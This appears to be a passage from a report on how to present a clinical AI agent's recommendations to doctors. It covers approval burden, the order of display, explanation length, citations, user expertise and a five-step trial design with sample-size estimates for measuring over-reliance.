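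Approval also takes time. The tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark needed 27 tool calls on average, so a doctor who took ten seconds to approve each call would spend four and a half minutes per task, and might soon approve everything without reading it. It is probably better to ask for approval only at steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as ordering a CT or ending the work-up, but this too needs testing.

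### Choosing a display

When an AI system shows its answer strongly affects how much people defer to it. *Do I Trust the AI?* distinguishes systems that show their answer at the start, systems that wait for the doctor's own judgement, and systems that respond only on request. In the dermatology study, participants deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians did this, and that deference was particularly strong when LLM explanations were shown first.

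Early advice can also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) in which general practitioners diagnosed more accurately when they received suggestions before forming hypotheses, while late suggestions helped little. The two results are compatible, because an early suggestion can bring a forgotten diagnosis to mind but can also make a wrong one harder to abandon. One compromise for our agent would be to show the ward doctor the vital signs, the X-ray report and which results are missing, let her record a diagnosis, and then show the recommendation. A trial should randomise this order and count missed diagnoses as well as cases where doctors followed wrong advice, because a display that prevents over-reliance by making doctors ignore the agent is not an improvement.

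Every physician in the CORA study recorded a view first, and many still gave up a right answer, so this step does not remove the risk. It would still be valuable once the agent is in use, because the hospital would have a record of whose minds the agent changed and in which direction.

Longer explanations are not necessarily better. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and its list of five diagnoses were similar in length, averaging 189 and 209 words, but had very different effects on adherence to wrong advice. In the study of agentic reasoning, physicians rejected the agent's transcript in 50 cases. Their main complaint in 21 of those cases was circular reasoning and overthinking, which made the transcripts slow to read. A hospital could compare a three-line summary, the same summary with expandable evidence, and the full reasoning, measuring how long doctors take with each.

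Studies should also measure any time savings. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked with or without an LLM. Physicians with the LLM took 519 seconds per case and scored 76% on reasoning, while those without it took 565 seconds and scored 74%. Neither difference was significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

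Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems showing citations tell the doctor when retrieval was weak, distinguish sources that support the answer from those that only cover the same subject, and require a check before she changes her answer. They also propose an experiment that could establish how citations affect doctors' decisions. Researchers would pair both right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, sources on the same topic that do not, sources that contradict it, or no sources. If doctors follow wrong answers more often with sources that are only on topic than with no sources, displaying those sources is causing harm.

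The participants should be the people who will use the system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation in breast imaging, found that participants with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the dermatology study's lead author told MIT IMES that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. Results from consultants therefore cannot show that a display is safe for junior doctors on night shifts.

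Before using an agent on patients, a hospital could test a display in five steps.

1. Collect simulated cases typical of its own patients, keep the agent's real errors, and plant some more.
2. Have clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the agent's output, unless the trial is testing the order of presentation.
3. Randomly assign each clinician to a display, including one with the recommendation alone and one that only invites reconsideration.
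4. Record the final decision, the time taken and a trust rating.
5. Report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

A trial needs enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but too many make clinicians more suspicious than they would be on the ward. It needs about 160 decisions on wrong advice for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. If each clinician sees four wrong recommendations, that means about 40 clinicians per display, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. By comparison, the finding that citations that appear to support wrong advice weaken resistance to it comes from 48 decisions in total.
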